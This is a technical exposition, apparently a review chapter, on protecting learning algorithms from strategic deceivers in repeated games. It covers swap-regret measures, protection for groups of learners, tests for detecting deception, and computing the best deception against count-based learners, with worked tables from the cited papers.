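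The learner needs to know what the opponent wants in order to design such an arrangement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that it has a list of possible types and the probability of each. They find the best no-regret rule for that list by linear programming. The program assigns an outcome to each type, chosen to maximize the learner's expected payoff under these conditions:

- The learner has no external regret in any of the outcomes.
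- Each type likes its own outcome at least as much as the outcomes meant for other types.
- Each type earns at least its Stackelberg value, since it could get that much by playing a fixed mix.

As in the example, the opponent chooses one of these outcomes and the learner cooperates to bring it about. If the opponent departs from it, the learner switches to a rule with low swap regret. Finding the best no-regret rule takes polynomial time in the size of the game and the number of types. This is surprising, because finding the best single mix to commit to against a list of types is NP-hard.

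A learner that accepts some external regret may do better still, but the best rule is much harder to compute. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can approximate it efficiently when either the game or the list of types is small. For a learner that cares only about its worst result across the list, they offer a shortcut that also works for large games. The learner starts with a high target for its own payoff and lowers it slightly each time the opponent's play proves that the target can't be guaranteed.

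If the list of types is wrong, a tailored rule can earn the learner less than a rule with low swap regret. Suppose the opponent in the example earns 3 when C meets R, 1 when B meets R, and nothing otherwise. Against a learner with low swap regret, this opponent would play R in every round, and the learner would respond with B and earn 7.1. If the learner offers to alternate, the opponent can earn 1.5 instead of 1, so it accepts and the learner gets only 5. The learner loses 2.1 a round by the mistake, slightly more than it gained against the opponent it had expected. Both rules are Pareto-optimal, so neither dominates the other.

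The case for low swap regret is strongest when the learner knows little about its opponent. A low-swap-regret rule uses only the learner's own payoffs, so it can't go wrong by relying on a mistaken list of opponent types or their probabilities. It also doesn't depend on the opponent understanding and believing the announced consequences of breaking a pattern. A learner with better information can keep this protection by starting from the menu of a low-swap-regret rule and adding only outcomes it has good reason to want. An opponent who isn't interested in the additions then faces the same choices as before.

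## Protecting learners with private information and groups of learners

A rule with low swap regret protects a learner who chooses from one list of actions and has no private information. Many learners do have private information, such as a buyer whose value for an item changes from day to day and who takes that day's value into account. Even if such a learner keeps its swap regret low separately for each value, a deceiver can still earn more than the deceiver's Stackelberg value.

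### A buyer with two values

In an example from *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, a seller sets a price of 0 or 1 each round. The buyer values the item at 1/4 (the low type) or 1/2 (the high type), with equal probability, and must decide whether to buy before seeing the price. If the seller announces a fixed mix of prices, only the average price matters to the buyer. Both types buy at an average price of 1/4, and only the high type buys at 1/2. Either way, the seller earns its Stackelberg value of 1/4 a round on average, which adds up to 300 over 1,200 rounds.

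Now suppose each type keeps buying as long as buying in every round so far would have been profitable overall. The seller charges 0 for 600 rounds and then 1 for 600 rounds. The totals below show what each type would have earned by buying in every round up to that point.

| Rounds | Price | Low type's total at the end | High type's total at the end | Who buys | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
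| 1–600 | 0 | 150 | 300 | Both types | 0 |
| 601–800 | 1 | 0 | 200 | Both types | 200 |
| 801–1,200 | 1 | −300 | 0 | High type only | 200 |

The seller earns 400, a third more than any fixed mix would bring. (The paper's figure is equivalent to 450, but it has the low type buying for 100 rounds after its total reaches zero.)

Neither type has any swap regret. The low type bought at an average price of 1/4, exactly its value, and stayed away only while the price was 1. The high type bought in every round at an average price of 1/2, also exactly its value. The seller has in effect charged the two types different prices, which it can't do with a fixed mix. Separate records still give the buyer some protection, since the paper proves that a seller facing such a buyer can't earn more in the long run than if it knew the buyer's type in each round and priced accordingly.

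### Swapping whole plans

The buyer's mistake can be seen by keeping a single record for both types. A *plan* specifies what the learner will do for each type it might have. The buyer has four plans: both types buy, only the high type buys, only the low type buys, or neither buys. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer followed the plan in which only the high type buys, and the price was always 1. If neither type had bought, the high type would have saved 1/2 in each of about 200 rounds, or 100 in total. The seller earned the same amount above its Stackelberg value.

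Measuring swap regret over plans therefore makes sense, but a learner who randomizes may not be following a definite plan. Suppose each type buys half the time. The learner could be tossing a coin between "both buy" and "neither buys", or between "only the low type buys" and "only the high type buys". A rule that replaces "both buy" with "neither buys" would stop all purchases under the first description and change nothing under the second.

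The paper's solution is *polytope swap regret*, which gives the learner the benefit of the doubt. It uses the descriptions that lead to the lowest regret:

min over descriptions p, max over rules f, of Σ u(f(pₜ), yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ).

Here xₜ is the learner's behaviour in round t, pₜ is a mix of plans that would produce this behaviour, f replaces each plan by a fixed alternative, and yₜ is the deceiver's action. (A polytope is a flat-sided shape. The learner's possible behaviours form one, and the plans are its corners.)

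If a learner's average polytope swap regret goes to zero, the deceiver can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run. The learner can drive this regret to zero by treating each plan as an action and running Blum and Mansour's method. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types, and with two actions and 20 types there are more than a million.

Games played over several moves, such as poker, have the same problem. A learner with ten decision points and three options at each has 59,049 plans.

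*Linear swap regret* is easier to control. It covers only swap rules that act directly on the learner's probabilities, so it doesn't matter which plans produced them. Every non-manipulable learner must keep its linear swap regret low, but low linear swap regret doesn't guarantee that a learner is non-manipulable. The same researchers used a computer search to find a game with two types and two actions in which a deceiver averages 0.7575 a round against a learner with no linear swap regret, more than the deceiver's Stackelberg value of 0.74.

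### Judging the record of play as a whole

The exact condition lies between these two measures. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues start by reducing the whole game to a record of how often each action of each type coincided with each action of the deceiver. They then divide this record into imaginary phases. In each phase k, the deceiver plays a fixed mix yₖ and the learner keeps to a fixed behaviour xₖ. *Profile swap regret* is what the learner would have gained by best responding in every phase, under the division that makes this gain smallest:

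T · min Σ λₖ · [max over x of u(x, yₖ) − u(xₖ, yₖ)],

where λₖ is the share of rounds in phase k. The phases don't have to correspond to actual stretches of play.

If profile swap regret is zero, the deceiver could have produced the same record by announcing a series of mixes and having the learner best respond to each, so it earns no more than its Stackelberg value. If profile swap regret is positive, then for some payoffs a deceiver would earn more from this record than from announcing any mix. A learner is therefore non-manipulable if and only if its average profile swap regret tends to zero.

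In the example with two buyer types, profile swap regret is again 100. The low type bought whenever the price was 0, so the price must be 1 throughout any phase in which it refuses. The high type's purchases in that phase are then a mistake, however one divides the record into phases.

The record is much smaller than the list of plans. With 20 types, two actions and two prices, it has 80 entries. Even so, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that calculating profile swap regret from a record is NP-hard. An efficient method would also make it possible to compute the Stackelberg value efficiently, which is hard when the learner has many types.

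Yet a learner can keep this regret low without being able to calculate it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that does so, and the deceiver's total gain over its Stackelberg value then grows only as √T. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, found a simpler method. The learner compares the actual record with a reference record in which it always best responds, and keeps a running total of the difference. In each round it does the following:

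1. Solve a zero-sum game in which an imaginary opponent tries to increase the total difference and the learner tries to prevent this.
2. Play the learner's part of the solution.
3. Take the imaginary opponent's part, pair it with the learner's best response to it, and add the pair to the reference record.

The real opponent can't push the difference further in its current direction than the imaginary one would. The squared size of the total difference therefore grows by at most a constant each round, so the average difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The method also keeps linear swap regret close to the theoretical minimum, but this requires a preprocessing step that may be slow.

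These guarantees depend on what the learner can observe. If it sees only what each of its own options would have earned, and not what the deceiver did, many games could have produced the same observations. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that such a learner must keep its polytope swap regret low to be safe in all of them. No efficient algorithm is known for this when there are many types, and *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* conjectured that none exists. A learner with many types therefore benefits greatly from seeing the deceiver's actions.

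### Several learners facing one deceiver

The owner of an online marketplace may face many sellers at once, each with its own pricing program. The owner sets the rules and has more data than any seller, and the sellers may not know exactly how it makes money. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a group could protect itself. It calls a group *jointly non-manipulable* if no deceiver, whatever its payoffs, can gain in the long run by varying its play instead of keeping to its best fixed mix of actions. Earlier results for several learners covered only single-item auctions.

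If the learners shared a source of random numbers that the deceiver couldn't see, the problem would reduce to the two-player case, because they could act as a single learner whose actions are the combinations of their individual actions. But competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they may share. Each learner then has to randomize independently.

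Another example from Collina and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Two learners and a deceiver each choose 0 or 1, and the learners earn 1 if all three choices match. If the learners share a coin flip that the deceiver can't see, they can use it to choose between both playing 0 and both playing 1, and they average 1/2 a round whatever the deceiver does. If they randomize independently and the deceiver knows their probabilities, they can't guarantee more than 1/4. If they agree to alternate between 0 and 1, the deceiver can predict their choices and avoid matching them.

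### Individually safe learners that a deceiver can manipulate

Low swap regret for each learner doesn't make the group jointly non-manipulable. In Collina and colleagues' counterexample, each of two learners earns 1 by matching the deceiver's choice of 0 or 1, and the deceiver earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners use the same version of Blum and Mansour's method and see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. They draw their actions independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2.

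The deceiver therefore wants to keep the learners as uncertain as possible. If it alternates between 0 and 1, neither action ever gets more than one round ahead, so p stays very close to 1/2 and the deceiver earns almost 1/2 a round. If it instead chooses at random with equal probability, one action will sometimes get well ahead by luck, and the learners will then favour that action and disagree less often. Choosing at random with any other fixed probabilities favours one action from the start.

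The proof establishes a gap of only about 0.00001 a round between alternating and the best fixed mix, because it uses very loose bounds. The true gap with these learning rates is closer to 0.016. Alternating also barely hurts the learners, since they match the deceiver about half the time either way. The example disproves the general claim that learners who are safe individually are also safe as a group, but it doesn't show that groups of such learners suffer large losses in practice.

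### Steering the group's play

Collina and colleagues constructed a rule for each learner that keeps that learner's swap regret low and, if every learner follows its rule, makes the group jointly non-manipulable. Like a single learner, the group offers the deceiver a menu of possible outcomes, and the learners must make this menu match a target set with the right properties.

The target is based on *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of independent strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If the deceiver plays a fixed mix, the learners face a game among themselves, which has at least one Nash equilibrium. The target set contains every outcome that combines a fixed mix with one of the resulting equilibria, along with all averages of such outcomes. No learner has swap regret anywhere in this set. An average can't give the deceiver a higher payoff than the best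 of the outcomes in it, so the deceiver does at least as well with a single fixed mix as with any changing sequence.

To steer play towards the target, the learners again keep a running total of the difference between the actual record and a reference record. Before each round, they imagine a deceiver whose only aim is to increase this difference, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game between that deceiver and themselves, using their own real payoffs. Each learner plays its part of the equilibrium, and they add the whole equilibrium to the reference record. The real deceiver can't increase the difference any faster than the imaginary one, so after T rounds the average outcome is within √(2/T) of the target set. After 10,000 rounds, that distance is at most about 0.014.

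The learners don't need to communicate during play, because they all see the deceiver's actions and can compute the same equilibrium, provided they have agreed in advance how to choose when there are several. They don't need to know the deceiver's payoffs, but they do need to know each other's, which may be unrealistic for competing sellers who can't even share random numbers.

Steering limits the deceiver to the target, but a fixed mix may not get the deceiver everything inside it. If the learners settle on an equilibrium that the deceiver dislikes, the deceiver might do better by varying its play. Collina and colleagues solve this by letting the deceiver choose an outcome from a public list. In an opening phase, which takes 10,000 rounds of a million-round game, the learners measure how often the deceiver plays one particular action, and this frequency encodes its choice. The learners then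 play their part of that outcome, and go back to steering if the deceiver departs too far from the corresponding mix.

Joint non-manipulability therefore gives a deceiver such as the marketplace owner no reason to vary its behaviour. This makes the owner easier for sellers to predict, but the owner may still earn a lot from a fixed strategy. Sellers who only want to cap the owner's earnings could leave out the opening phase, because steering alone limits the owner to the best outcome in the target set.

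### Why the computation is hard

A single learner can protect itself by solving a zero-sum game in each round, which takes polynomial time. But independent learners have to find a Nash equilibrium, and there is no known fast general method for this. Collina and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable, even if each learner needs only low external regret.

Their proof starts with an arbitrary game between two learners and adds a deceiver who can bet that one of them should have played a particular action. The bet pays whatever that learner would have gained by switching to the action, and loses money if switching would have hurt the learner. The deceiver can also decline to bet and earn 0. It sees the learners' probabilities before deciding, so it can make money whenever they are not at a Nash equilibrium, but earns nothing if they are.

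If the learners are jointly protected, the deceiver's average winnings must shrink towards zero. The learners must then be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, so anyone could find an approximate equilibrium by running their algorithms and picking a round at random. A fast way to protect any group of learners would therefore also be a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria.

Collina and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can protect the learners in every game unless PPAD ⊆ FBPP. *PPAD* is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A typical example is following a path through an enormous maze from a known entrance to an exit that must exist. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in this class. *FBPP* contains the search problems that a computer can reliably solve in polynomial time using random numbers.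 PPAD ⊆ FBPP would mean that every problem in PPAD can be solved this way, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

This result concerns the worst case. Some games have equilibria that are easy to find, and small games are manageable in any case.

Shared random numbers would also make the computation easier, because the learners could then aim for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player receives a recommendation based on a common random draw and none gains by departing from it. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues note that players can compute one in polynomial time when the game has an ordinary table of payoffs, but prove that for polytope games in general, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The question is still open for the special case of games played over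 several moves.

### When one learner defects

A learner that follows the group's rule takes a risk, because its part of the equilibrium is a good choice only if the others play theirs. Collina and colleagues therefore add a test each learner can run privately. The learner occasionally plays a random action, in about 3% of rounds in a million-round game. It uses its own payoffs to estimate how much it would have gained by swapping actions, and compares that estimate with the gain it would expect if everyone followed the rule. If the difference becomes too large, the learner permanently switches to a version of Blum and Mansour's method that needs only its own payoffs.

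With this test, each learner that follows the protocol has vanishing swap regret whatever the others do, but the group's joint protection holds only if everyone complies. False alarms are extremely rare, though the test can't identify who defected and doesn't detect departures from the protocol that don't affect the learner's own swap regret.

The test is also slow to react. With two learners, two actions each and payoffs from −1 to 1, the average difference after a million rounds has to exceed about 0.62 a round before a learner switches. The opening phase weakens the guarantees further, because the learners can list only a limited number of outcomes and have to accept approximate ones. This adds about 4/log T to the bound on each learner's average swap regret. That term is still 0.29 after a million rounds and 0.14 after a trillion.

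## Detecting a deceiver and responding to it

A learner can also watch for signs of deception and change its play when it finds them. This works only if the deceiver at some point behaves differently from an honest player.

### What a test can show

In the guard game, a (3, 1) attacker can pose as type (1, 1) forever undetected. One of the poachers in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* can do the same, because it copies another type that responds honestly. More data can't help the defender in either case. A test can detect a deceiver only if the deceiver changes its behaviour or behaves in a way that is improbable for every type the learner considers.

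Many learners compare types by Bayesian updating, which raises the probability of the types that best predicted the other party's actions. This ranks the types but doesn't show whether any of them is right. Suppose a defender considers one type that attacks A half the time and another that attacks A a quarter of the time, then sees 90 attacks on A in 100 rounds. The defender becomes almost certain that it faces the first type, even though the probability of that type attacking A 90 or more times in 100 rounds is less than 10⁻¹⁶.

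*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test of whether a single model of the other player is correct. The learner simulates what the model would have done, scores the real and simulated actions against the model's predictions, and rejects the model if the real score is unusual compared with the simulated ones. If it keeps rejecting the model, it can look for another or fall back on its maximin strategy. With well-chosen scores, the test was nearly always right about simulated players who ignored past actions. It often failed to reject wrong models of players who reacted to the learner, because a model may be wrong only about situations that the learner's play never creates. Accuracy improved when the learner acted at random and so saw more of the other player's reactions.

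A learner that repeats an ordinary test after every round will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this with imaginary bets. Suppose an honest attacker would choose target A or B with equal probability, and the defender suspects a deceiver who chooses A 60% of the time. The defender starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 after each attack on A and by 0.8 after each attack on B, and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the attacker is honest, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

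By their formula, the defender catches the suspected deceiver within about 240 rounds on average. If the deceiver chose A only 51% of the time and the defender bet accordingly, this upper limit on the average would rise to about 23,000 rounds. In general, a deviation one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect. Simulations of a simple soccer game showed the same pattern. A deceiver can therefore delay detection by deviating less, though it will usually gain less too.

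This test requires the defender to know how an honest player would behave. Gauthier and colleagues also have a version that instead uses the players' payoffs to check whether any player would have earned more by switching to another action. But a deceiver who has successfully faked its payoffs may pass that version.

### How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose opponent reasons more deeply than the learner can model. (An IPOMDP is a framework for planning around other players' beliefs.) The simplest players in their hierarchy react to events without modelling anyone. A level-0 player assumes its opponent is one of these simple players and tries to infer which kind. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is at level 0, so it can predict what the opponent will conclude from each move. The level-0 player cannot model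 an opponent that makes these predictions.

Their main example is an ultimatum game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A level-0 receiver considers three kinds of simple sender. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish and value a deal only for what they keep beyond a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. Selfish senders start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver should hold out for more. Refusing a random sender doesn't raise its later offers, so the receiver should accept any offer it makes.

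A selfish level-1 sender exploits this by posing as a random one. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting them after the sender cuts them sharply. The low offers don't change the receiver's mind because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so ten offers of 0.1 in a row are as likely as any other particular sequence of ten. The receiver ends up with about 0.1 a round, compared with an average of 0.5 from a sender who really is random.

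### Testing for the unexplained

Alon and colleagues give the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without having to understand the deception. After each round, it does the following:

1. For each type it considers, simulate 200 sequences of play.
2. Compress each sequence with gzip, a common program that shortens files by removing repetition. Reject the type if the opponent's real sequence compresses unusually well or unusually badly. (If a type's actions don't depend on the history, the learner can compare their frequencies instead.)
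3. Compare the learner's total payoff with the totals it would expect from that type, and reject the type if the real total is unusually high or low.
4. Never reconsider a rejected type. Once no types are left, stop predicting the opponent and switch to a defensive policy.

A long run of identical offers compresses too well to look random, and a long run of low offers leaves the receiver with too little money.

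The right defensive policy depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the learner can play its maximin strategy, which also limits what the opponent can earn. In other games, this may not deter deception. In the three-action game of the earlier sections, for example, the learner's maximin action is Right, which is what the deceiver wants it to play. For the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues therefore use a *grim trigger*, in which the receiver refuses every offer after detecting a deceiver, leaving both players with nothing.

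The simulated deceiver knows how the test works. It still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and make some higher ones to keep the receiver's total within the expected range. When concessions are no longer worth making, it lets the receiver raise the alarm. With one choice of settings, the mechanism reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

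The receiver's own payoff improved less reliably. The next table shows its average per round across 25 combinations of settings.

| Sender | Without the mechanism | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 at best, below 0.05 at worst |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only at the most lenient setting |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, less at strict ones |

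The sender with the higher threshold can improve its offers only slightly, so it usually triggers the punishment early and both players earn very little. The mechanism limits a deceiver's gains more effectively than it helps the receiver.

### Outwitting a deceiver

The second test used a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. Only the row player may know which table is in force, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end of the 12 rounds. The tables list the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative of each.

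| | Game 1: L | Game 1: M | Game 1: R | Game 2: L | Game 2: M | Game 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows it is in game 1 chooses Top, which has the higher average payoff if the column player chooses at random. A level-0 column player infers from this choice that it is in game 1 and plays M, so both get 0. A level-1 row player opens with Bottom instead, so the column player infers that it is in game 2, plays L and loses 4. The average gap between the two players' payoffs was 7, close to the maximum of 8.

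A level-2 column player sees through this trick. It answers Bottom with R and earns 2 a round from the row player, who has no model of such an opponent and attributes the surprising moves to chance. Alon and colleagues gave their mechanism to this row player. The row player can't check its total payoff during the game, but it can tell that the column player's moves are not typical of level 0. It then switches to its maximin action, Top, the column player responds with M, and both get 0. The mechanism saves the row player, an outwitted deceiver, 2 a round. It does not protect the level-0 column player, who had lost twice as much.

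### False alarms and suspicion

The mechanism often punishes honest players. Even the most lenient setting accepts only results between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations, so an honest sender should fail about one check in five. The receiver runs two checks after every round and never reconsiders a rejection. The chance of a false alarm against a random sender was below 0.5 at the most lenient setting and close to 1 at the strictest.

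The best settings gain the receiver about 0.1 per round against the deceiver with the lower threshold. Lenient settings lose the receiver roughly the same amount against a truly random sender, so the mechanism is worth having only if deceivers are fairly common or if it discourages them from playing at all.

A betting test could reduce false alarms. Each round, the receiver might bet half of its imaginary stake that the sender will repeat its last offer. At odds that would be fair against a random sender, each repeat multiplies the stake by 6, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 216. A random sender would have at most a 1% chance of ever raising it to 100. But a deceiver who knew about this bet could vary its offers, so the receiver would still have to check its total payoff.

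The mechanism can also punish generosity, because it reacts to unusually high totals as well as unusually low ones. Alon and colleagues note that a learner could ignore high totals, but the generosity may be part of a longer deception.

They compare an overactive mechanism to paranoia in people. One explanation of paranoia is that a person reasons too deeply about other people's intentions. Another, suggested by the simulations, is that a person has too narrow an idea of normal behaviour and takes harmless surprises as signs of a threat. Such a person could be suspicious without a theory of what others are plotting. This is a hypothesis, since the simulations include no data from people.

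### A defender who expects lies

A learner can also allow for deception from the start. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who knows the possible types of attacker and how likely each one is. In each round, the defender and attacker move at the same time, then see each other's moves. The defender updates its beliefs after every attack, accounting for how often each type would lie.

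A two-round version of the guard game shows the difference this makes. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be type (3, 1) or type (1, 3), and the defender guards each target half the time in the first round. A naive defender assumes that the first attack reveals the attacker's type. After an attack on B, it concludes that the attacker is type (1, 3) and guards B three quarters of the time in the second round. A (3, 1) attacker therefore loses 1 by attacking B first, but gains 1.5 by attacking the poorly guarded A in the second round. The same holds for a (1, 3) attacker with the targets swapped, so both types always lie in the first round.

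Against a wary defender, there is an equilibrium in which each type of attacker lies half the time, so the defender learns nothing about the attacker's type from the first attack. In the second round, the defender guards the target attacked in the first round with probability two thirds, which makes lying and honesty equally profitable for the attacker.

| Defender | Chance of a lie | Attacker's total payoff | Defender's total payoff |
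|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100% | 2.75 | −1.25 |
| Wary | 50% | 2.50 | −1.00 |

The wary defender does better because it is not misled, even though it learns nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues compute such equilibria for larger games. In an equilibrium, both players use only actions that maximize their immediate and future payoffs combined. The researchers' program searches over how often the defender guards each target, and how often each type of attacker attacks it, after every possible history. It minimizes the largest violation of the equilibrium conditions, and when that violation is zero, the strategies form an equilibrium.

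The histories need to include only the attacker's past choices, because Nguyen and colleagues proved that in at least one equilibrium, the strategies don't depend on where the guards have been. With five targets, three rounds and two types, this leaves 31 histories and 465 probabilities to find. With one guard, recording the guard's position as well would raise the number of histories to 651. Even with this reduction, games of this size took more than 24 minutes to solve, so the method is impractical for long games.

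Their experiments used random games with rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, and each result was averaged over 220 games. Attackers lied most when the defender began with real doubt about their type, since a nearly certain defender is hard to sway. They also lied more when there were more targets and less when there were more guards. In three-round games with five targets and two types, a naive defender lost significantly more to a deceptive attacker than to a myopic one. A wary defender avoided most of this loss, and the attacker lost most of its gain.

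Lying may disappear if the defender announces its mixed strategy before each attack. For two targets, two types and one guard, Nguyen and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in which the attacker always plays its myopic best response. The result requires positive rewards, negative penalties and a defender that does not randomize over which mixed strategy to announce. They leave larger games to future work.

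*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) applies the idea of a wary defender to learning from past attack data. Its method uses data that the attacker has manipulated to estimate how the attacker would really behave.

A wary defender has to know each attacker type's payoffs and probability, and how long the game will last. It also assumes that the attacker follows the equilibrium. If the real attacker isn't one of these types, Bayesian updating will still settle on the types that fit best. The mechanism of Alon and colleagues needs models of the expected opponents but no model of the deceiver, so it can react to a kind of opponent the learner didn't anticipate. A learner could use both methods, updating its beliefs as a wary defender does while some known type fits the evidence and switching to a defensive policy when none does.

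### Deterrence with an unreliable test

A threat of punishment can deter deception even if the learner often fails to detect it. In an example from *Epistemic Traps* (2026), deception yields 100 if it goes unnoticed and −100 if it is caught, while honesty always yields 10. Deception stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 45%. If the penalty were −1,000 instead, a chance of just over 8% would be enough.

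In a repeated game, the learner can punish a deceiver by refusing to deal with it again. Suppose an honest sender in a long ultimatum game keeps 0.5 a round, while a deceiver keeps 0.9 a round until the receiver catches it and nothing afterwards. If the sender's discount factor γ is 0.9, honesty is the better choice only if the receiver has at least about a 9% chance of catching a deceiver each round. If γ is 0.99, a chance of 0.8% is enough, because a patient sender has more to lose. Delaying the learner's response complements this punishment because it works best against impatient deceivers.

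False alarms weaken the threat of punishment because they make honesty less rewarding. If the receiver also had a 1% chance in each round of wrongly punishing an honest sender, it would need a 2.6% chance of catching a deceiver to deter one with a γ of 0.99. The game would be worth half as much to an honest sender, and an equally patient receiver would lose just as much.

The deceiver also has to know about the threat and believe it, as with a reporting policy. Alon and colleagues' deceiver can predict exactly when the receiver will stop cooperating, and the receiver's program forces it to carry out the punishment. A receiver who could reconsider would be tempted to accept the next offer, since even 0.1 is better than nothing. Alon and colleagues suggest that if the players can communicate, a warning may be enough to change the deceiver's behaviour, which would also make a false alarm less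 harmful.

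## Testing a learner by computing the best deception against it

Detection takes place during play, when a deceiver may already have profited. A designer can also test a learner beforehand by computing how much an ideal deceiver would earn against it. Ahmadi and colleagues developed methods for this calculation from the deceiver's perspective, but a designer can use them to find out how badly a learner could fail.

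The test computes the deception bonus, the amount by which the deceiver's best sequence of actions beats its best announced mix over the whole game. Finding that sequence is hard because even a deceiver with only two actions has more than a million sequences to choose from in a 20-round game.

### Learners that only count

The search is much shorter if the learner ignores the order of past actions. A learning rule is *count-based* if the learner's next action, or mix of actions, depends only on how many times the other party has played each action. Follow-the-leader and multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate are count-based. Blum and Mansour's method isn't, because each adviser's record depends on how often the learner was consulting that adviser at the time.

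In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, shown here with renamed actions, the learner tries to match the deceiver's choice of Heads or Tails. It can also pass for a tiny payoff. The first number in each cell is the deceiver's payoff.

| | Learner plays Heads | Learner plays Tails | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays Heads | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.01 |
| Deceiver plays Tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

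If the deceiver announces an even mix, the learner passes and the deceiver earns 0. If the mix clearly favours one side, the learner guesses that side and wins on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner follows the leader. It guesses whichever side the deceiver has played more often and passes when the counts are equal, except in the first round, when it guesses Heads by default.

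Two histories with the same counts lead to the same behaviour from this learner, so the deceiver needs to remember only the more profitable one. This makes the problem suitable for *dynamic programming*, which builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. Let V(c) be the most the deceiver can have earned by the time its action counts are c. Then

V(c) = max over i of [V(c − eᵢ) + u(aᵢ, f(c − eᵢ))].

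Here aᵢ is the last action played, c − eᵢ is the list of counts before that action, f gives the learner's response to those counts, and u is the deceiver's average payoff. The next table applies this formula to a six-round game.

| | 0 Heads | 1 Heads | 2 Heads | 3 Heads | 4 Heads | 5 Heads | 6 Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Tails | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| 1 Tails | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
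| 2 Tails | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | | |
| 3 Tails | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| 4 Tails | −2 | 0 | 2 | | | | |
| 5 Tails | −3 | −1 | | | | | |
| 6 Tails | −4 | | | | | | |

To reach two Heads and two Tails, for example, the deceiver can start from one Heads and two Tails, where it has earned at most 2. The learner has seen more Tails, so it guesses Tails. The deceiver plays Heads and earns 1, for a total of at most 3.

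The entries on the lower diagonal are the totals after six rounds. The highest is 4, for three Heads and three Tails. The deceiver can reach it by alternating Tails and Heads, starting with Tails, and scoring 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The deception bonus is 4, and in a longer game it grows by 1 every two rounds.

A designer can run the same calculation on other learners and compare the results. To test multiplicative weights at Hartline's learning rate, the designer changes only the learner's responses in the calculation. The deceiver's best sequence still alternates but now earns about 0.35 on average over the six rounds.

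The running time is proportional to k²·n·Tᵏ, where the deceiver has k actions, the learner has n, and the game lasts T rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the table has about half a million entries if the deceiver has two actions and more than eight trillion if it has five.

### What a few trial attacks can miss

Testing a learner with a few plausible attacks, instead of computing the best deception, can miss a serious weakness. Ahmadi and colleagues constructed several games that show how this can happen.

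A plausible attack is to predict the learner's next move and choose the action that earns the most against it, but this can do worse than honest play. In a version of one of their games, the deceiver's first action earns it 1 if the learner plays Left and 10 if the learner plays Right, while its second action always earns 0. A deceiver using this attack never chooses the second action, so the learner stays with Left and the deceiver earns 1 a round. If the deceiver alternates between its actions, the learner plays Right in every second round and the deceiver averages 5. It could earn almost as much honestly by announcing a nearly even mix of the two actions.

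The weakness may also appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose the deceiver in the coin game has a third action, Cheat, which takes 100 from a learner that passes and has no effect otherwise. The deceiver can earn 102 in three rounds by playing Tails, then Heads, then Cheat. No announced mix earns more than about 0.01 a round, because the learner won't pass if the probability of Cheat is above about 1 in 10,000.

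Finally, the preparation can take a very long time. In another game, the deceiver gets a prize only after the effects of four other actions on the learner's totals have cancelled out exactly. The sizes of those effects are prime numbers (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the deceiver needs 12,900 rounds of preparation, and a trial of 10,000 rounds would not detect the deception.

### Learners with limited memory

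Some learners use only the last m rounds, which can make them easier to deceive. If the learner in the coin game remembers three rounds, then once its memory is full the counts are never equal and it never passes. A deceiver who alternates then earns 1 in every round from the fourth onwards, twice as much as against a learner with a full memory.

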